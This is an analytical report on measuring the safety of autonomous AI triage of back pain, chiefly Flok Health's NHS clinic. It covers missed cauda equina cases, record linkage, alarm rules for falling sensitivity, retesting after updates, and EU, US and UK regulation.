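A service need not return to full review after a single miss. A system that catches 90% of 154 cases a year will still miss about 15, and some of those patients will have had no warning symptom when they used it. At first, the cause of a miss matters more than the number of misses. If the system missed a case even though the patient reported a numb groin, it will probably miss the next patient who reports one, and the service should restore full review that day.

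A service that has redeployed its triage staff cannot return to full clinician review overnight, so it should keep enough clinicians available to do that work. Someone other than the vendor should decide whether to switch back.

### Flok Health's back-pain clinic

Flok Health, a Cambridge company, is the clearest British example of wide autonomy. Its app assesses and treats back pain without a clinician. Patients watch videos of a physiotherapist and answer multiple-choice questions, and their answers help determine the next video. According to Flok Health's *Patient Information* (2025), the software is for people with non-specific low back pain, with or without sciatica on one side. Its intended use therefore excludes pain in both legs, the strongest sign of cauda equina syndrome that patients can report themselves.

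Flok tried the clinic on more than 1,000 NHS staff in four organisations between May and December 2023. NHS Lothian published the triage results for its own staff. The software immediately approved 92% for treatment and sent 5% to another service, such as a GP or the 111 line. Flok's clinicians assessed the remaining 3% by video or phone and cleared all but one for treatment. The account mentions no silent run, and clinicians saw very few of the patients before treatment began.

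NHS Lothian reports that no red flags were missed "as far as Flok is aware". Marsh (2024), in *First NHS physiotherapy clinic run by AI to start this year*, wrote that the company had received no reports of missed red flags. Flok followed up only patients it had directed elsewhere. This shows whether those referrals were necessary, but any missed patient would be among the roughly 95% whom the clinic accepted.

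The company could learn something about that group from weekly video appointments, at which the software monitored patients' symptoms. But someone who went to hospital with a numb groin and stopped opening the app would look like any other patient who had lost interest. Among 1,000 people with new back pain, we would also expect only 0.15 to 0.8 cases of cauda equina syndrome, so a clean record was likely, or at least quite possible, whatever the software did. NHS staff are also of working age and probably better than most people at recognising a symptom worth reporting.

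Larger trials followed. NHS Lothian opened the clinic to patients from July 2024 to March 2025. The planned evaluation included safety, but Flok would collect the data for most outcomes, with extra data from the health board's analysts, according to *AI Physio Pathway*, a page from HISES, the health innovation body for south-east Scotland. In Cambridgeshire, more than 2,500 patients used the clinic over 12 weeks in 2025. Digital Health's *AI physio clinic more than halves NHS back pain waiting list* reports that the back-pain waiting list fell by 55%, though the same initiative included extra clinics with human staff.

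In the Cambridgeshire pilot, the digital clinic fully managed 98% of patients, and 2%, about 50 people, needed or asked for a transfer back to face-to-face care (HISES's *Initial Flok Health data revealed from Cambridgeshire Community Services NHS Trust pilot*). This is the Cambridgeshire figure closest to a safety result, but the 2% would not include anyone who went straight to an emergency department without telling the clinic.

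Regulators meanwhile gave the software more freedom. Europe classifies medical devices by risk. Manufacturers can generally certify Class I devices themselves, while an independent body must assess Class IIa devices. McMillan (2025), in *Flok Health's AI technology breaks the mould*, reports that the company moved from Class I to Class IIa in autumn 2025, which allows the software to make diagnostic decisions and discharge patients with no human check. By February 2026 the clinic covered 11 NHS regions, where 2.4 million patients could use it (Digital Health, *AI physiotherapy clinic expands across 11 NHS regions*, 2026).

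Other official bodies have been slower. NICE's *Digital technologies for managing non-specific low back pain* (March 2024) recommended Flok's product only for research, because there was little or no evidence about it. The committee added that tools open to self-referral need safeguards to identify and escalate red flags, and one of its experts noted that there was no evidence about people who refer themselves. NICE reviewed the guidance in April 2026 and left Flok's status unchanged. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health providers in England, registered the company in March 2023. As of late November 2026, the CQC's page for the service, *Flok Health*, still carried a notice that inspectors had not visited.

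By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published an independent evaluation of the clinic's safety. HISES described the Lothian evaluation as under way with promising early results. The public summary of *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (Smith-Garrett, 2026) describes the pilot but gives no findings.

The clinic may be safe, and its narrow intended use and fixed questions may make it safer than a chatbot that holds an open conversation. But the published evidence does not show whether it catches 95% of serious causes or only half.

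The NHS could probably find out whether the clinic misses cases of cauda equina syndrome. If each of the 11 regions supplied patients at Cambridgeshire's rate, the clinic would assess about 119,000 people a year, including 18 to 95 with the condition. This is a rough upper estimate, because some regions are single boroughs and the pilot drew on a backlog. Digital Health reports that the service records every interaction and outcome in the patient's electronic health record, which means much of the data needed to trace those patients already exists.

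The question will become harder as the company expands. It planned to launch services for hip pain, knee pain and women's pelvic health in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Flok Health raises $12.5M to scale an AI physiotherapist* (2026). Results for back pain are weak evidence of how well the software will triage these conditions. Patients with pelvic problems will often have numbness or bladder trouble from childbirth, so it will be harder for software to recognise the few whose symptoms come from compressed nerves. The evaluation should start again at silent running for each new condition.

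The clinic's success also makes it hard to switch off. When the 2023 trial at Cambridge University Hospitals ended, the waiting list for face-to-face appointments grew by more than 50%. A manager who saw an uncertain safety signal would have to weigh it against a similar increase in the waiting list.

### Finding the missed patients

The most complete method is record linkage, which matches a list of the system's users against hospital, scan and death records. Evaluators can search forwards, by checking what happened to each user over the next 90 days. They can also search backwards, by checking whether each patient who had surgery for cauda equina syndrome had used the system beforehand. Both searches should include escalated patients, so that evaluators can calculate sensitivity.

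Diagnosis codes alone are not enough to find every case. At the error rates in the Scottish study, a service with 154 real cases a year would find about 400 coded patients, of whom 96 would have the syndrome. A clinician can read 400 sets of notes in a few weeks, but the other 58 cases would have to come from operation lists and scan reports.

Death records cover people who never reached a specialist, such as someone who died at home of a spinal infection. The certificate may mention only sepsis, so a clinician should read the notes of any reassured patient who died within the window. NICE recommends a similar approach for studying whether back-pain software works. Its *Approach to evidence generation* suggests using secure data environments, protected systems where researchers can analyse linked patient records, and notes that the West Midlands one specialises in muscle and joint conditions.

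Linkage fails for patients who move away, use a private hospital or give the wrong details. Callbacks to a random sample of reassured patients can measure how often this happens. Suppose callers reach 1,000 people, 40 of whom went to hospital about their back, and the linked records contain 34 of those 40 visits. Linkage then finds about 85% of visits, so if the records show 12 misses, the true number is probably about 14. Callbacks are much less useful for finding misses directly. In the earlier example with 16 missed cases of the syndrome among 80,000 reassured patients, 1,000 calls would have an 18% chance of reaching even one.

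Complaints and legal claims arrive late and come from patients who were badly harmed and had the energy to pursue a case, so their number is a poor estimate of how often misses occur. They are still valuable because a claim file may contain the patient's exact words and the software's reply, which may reveal a fault that would affect other people.

#### Why reports undercount

A company that waits for reports will hear about very few of its misses. Somebody first has to diagnose the patient. Then the patient or a doctor has to connect the diagnosis with a questionnaire filled in weeks earlier, decide that the advice was wrong and find out where to report it. Hospital staff may never learn that the patient used an app.

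Suppose that 40% of missed patients or their doctors link the outcome to the triage advice, half of those think the advice was at fault, and 30% of those report it. Only 6% of misses would then produce a report, and a service with 15 misses in a year would have a 40% chance of receiving none (0.94^15). These percentages are invented, but the true share of misses reported would have to be far higher for an absence of reports to be reassuring. Patients who die cannot report, so the worst misses may be among the least likely to appear.

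Reporting rates also change for reasons unrelated to safety. A newspaper story about one missed patient could triple the reports in a month, even if the software worked exactly as before. Services should still investigate every report, but they cannot use the count to judge whether the system is getting better or worse.

### An alarm rule

Evaluators can use linked records to count misses and watch for a rise. Suppose a service assesses a million people with new back pain a year. At the military cohort's rate, 154 would have cauda equina syndrome. A system with 90% sensitivity would miss 15.4 a year, or about 1.3 a month. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss 46.2 a year, or about 3.9 a month.

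Monthly counts vary by chance, so the rule must allow for some bad months. If misses occur independently at an average of λ a month, the chance of exactly k misses in a month is

λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

With λ at 1.28, the chance of five or more misses in a month is 1.0%, so a rule that raises the alarm at five would give a false alarm about once every eight years. With λ at 3.85, the chance is 34%, so the alarm would take about 2.9 months on average (1 ÷ 0.34).

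A cumulative sum chart keeps a running score that also uses counts from earlier months. Each month, evaluators add the number of misses to the score, subtract two, and reset the score to zero if it is negative. They raise the alarm when it reaches four. Starting from zero, monthly counts of 4, 3 and 3 give scores of 2, 3 and 4, so the alarm comes in the third month even though no single month looked alarming.

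| Alarm when | False alarms, on average | Time to detect a fall to 70% | Time to detect a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more misses in a month | Every 2 years | 1.9 months | 3.9 months |
| Five or more misses in a month | Every 8 years | 2.9 months | 8.5 months |
| Running score reaches four | Every 10 years | 2.7 months | 6.3 months |

The rule that allows a false alarm every two years may be the best one here, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. A hospital that had to withdraw the system at every alarm would prefer one of the other rules.

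These times assume that evaluators learn of each miss immediately. Diagnosis often takes weeks, and hospital records take weeks more to reach researchers. If these delays total two months, the running score triggers the alarm nearly five months after sensitivity fell to 70%. By then the system will have missed about 12 more people than it would have at 90%.

Incomplete records slow the alarm further. If evaluators relied on diagnosis codes and found only 62% of the misses, they would see 0.8 a month before the fall and 2.4 after it. An alarm set at four a month would then give a false alarm about every nine years, but would take 4.5 months to detect the fall, plus the delays. A service with 100,000 patients a year instead of a million would need ten times as long to collect the same evidence, so the rule that took 2.9 months would take 29.

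Services can shorten the wait by also tracking near-misses, meaning patients the system reassured who later had an emergency scan for the syndrome. At about 20 scans for each confirmed case, 154 cases a year would mean about 3,100 scans, or 59 a week. If the system had already reassured 10% of those patients, evaluators would see about six near-misses a week. If the share rose to 30%, they would see about 18 and notice the change within a week or two. As before, suspected cases may not resemble confirmed ones, and doctors may also change how readily they order scans.

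A change shows up even sooner in the share of all patients whom the system escalates. With 19,000 users a week and 20% escalated, chance shifts the weekly figure by only about 0.3 percentage points, so a drop to 18% would be obvious. The drop would not show that anyone had been harmed, and a better system might escalate fewer people. But an unexplained drop is a good reason to read records that week instead of waiting months for diagnoses.

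### What an update does to earlier evidence

Evidence about a system applies to the version tested. Changing a threshold, the wording of a question or the underlying language model can change which patients the system misses, even if the product keeps its name. Flok Health lists its software as version 3.2.0, manufactured on 3 April 2025. Presumably the 2023 trials used an earlier version, and the Cambridgeshire pilot, which ran from February to June 2025, may have used two. General chatbots change more often, and the version of ChatGPT Health that missed emergencies is no longer available.

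Frequent updates can leave every version almost untested. If a company with 154 cases a year released a new version each month, each version would handle about 13 cases before the next one replaced it. Catching all 13 would support a sensitivity of only 79%.

Developers can reuse some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same saved cases. Suppose the old version caught 59 of 59, which supports a sensitivity of at least 95%. If the new version also escalates all 299 saved cases the old one escalated, it probably misses no more than about 1% of the cases the old one would catch. Its sensitivity should then be at least 94%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they provide weaker evidence than a fresh test of 299 cases would.

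Replaying saved cases works well for fixed questionnaires, as long as the questions have not changed. It works badly for chatbots, because the new version may ask questions that the saved conversation does not answer. A safer course for chatbots is to return to silent running, in which patients answer the new version while a clinician or the old version makes the decisions. Evaluators should also restart the alarm rule's score on the day of an update and record misses by version. Otherwise the old version's good record can delay detection of a bad update for months.

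### Rules and plans at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the bodies drafting the technical standards had missed their deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October, those bodies had published one standard, on quality management.

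AI built into medical devices has until 2 August 2028 to comply, and Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that such products will also have to comply with the EU's existing device law. Many triage products could count as both medical devices and emergency triage, in which case the earlier deadline may apply. It is debatable whether an app for ordinary back pain counts as emergency triage, even though its worst error is to miss an emergency.

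In the United States, software that advises patients directly is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, because the exemption for decision-support software covers only tools for health professionals. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They can also ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for changes and, if the agency agrees, make those changes without a new application.

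Since June 2025, Great Britain has required manufacturers to run a monitoring system for each device and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The American and British deadlines both start when the company learns of the event, so a company that never links its records to hospital diagnoses can meet them while knowing of almost none of its misses. The British rules may soon change, since the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare (Chartered Society of Physiotherapy's *Government backs AI Commission recommendations, shaped with CSP input* (2026)). Regulators could fix this reporting problem by requiring companies to link their records to hospital diagnoses as a condition of autonomous use.

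The largest British test of these arrangements will be the NHS App. In July 2026 the government announced that AI in the app would assess symptoms and direct patients in England to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the tool should reach 200,000 patients in its first year and all users by April 2028. The government cited a Sussex trial in which phone queues for GP appointments fell by 29%, a measure of access rather than safety.

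The first year will provide very little evidence about how well the tool detects rare causes of back pain. If 4% of the 200,000 patients ask about their backs, as in general practice, the tool will assess 8,000 of them. Between one and six will have cauda equina syndrome. A tool with 90% sensitivity would most likely miss none of these cases, but one with 70% sensitivity would also have a good chance of missing none. If the tool is poor overall, this will show up sooner in more common emergencies, such as heart attacks and strokes. For back pain, the NHS would need to test the tool on confirmed cases from hospital registers and run it silently beside the 111 line before April 2028, then link hospital records for every user from the first day.
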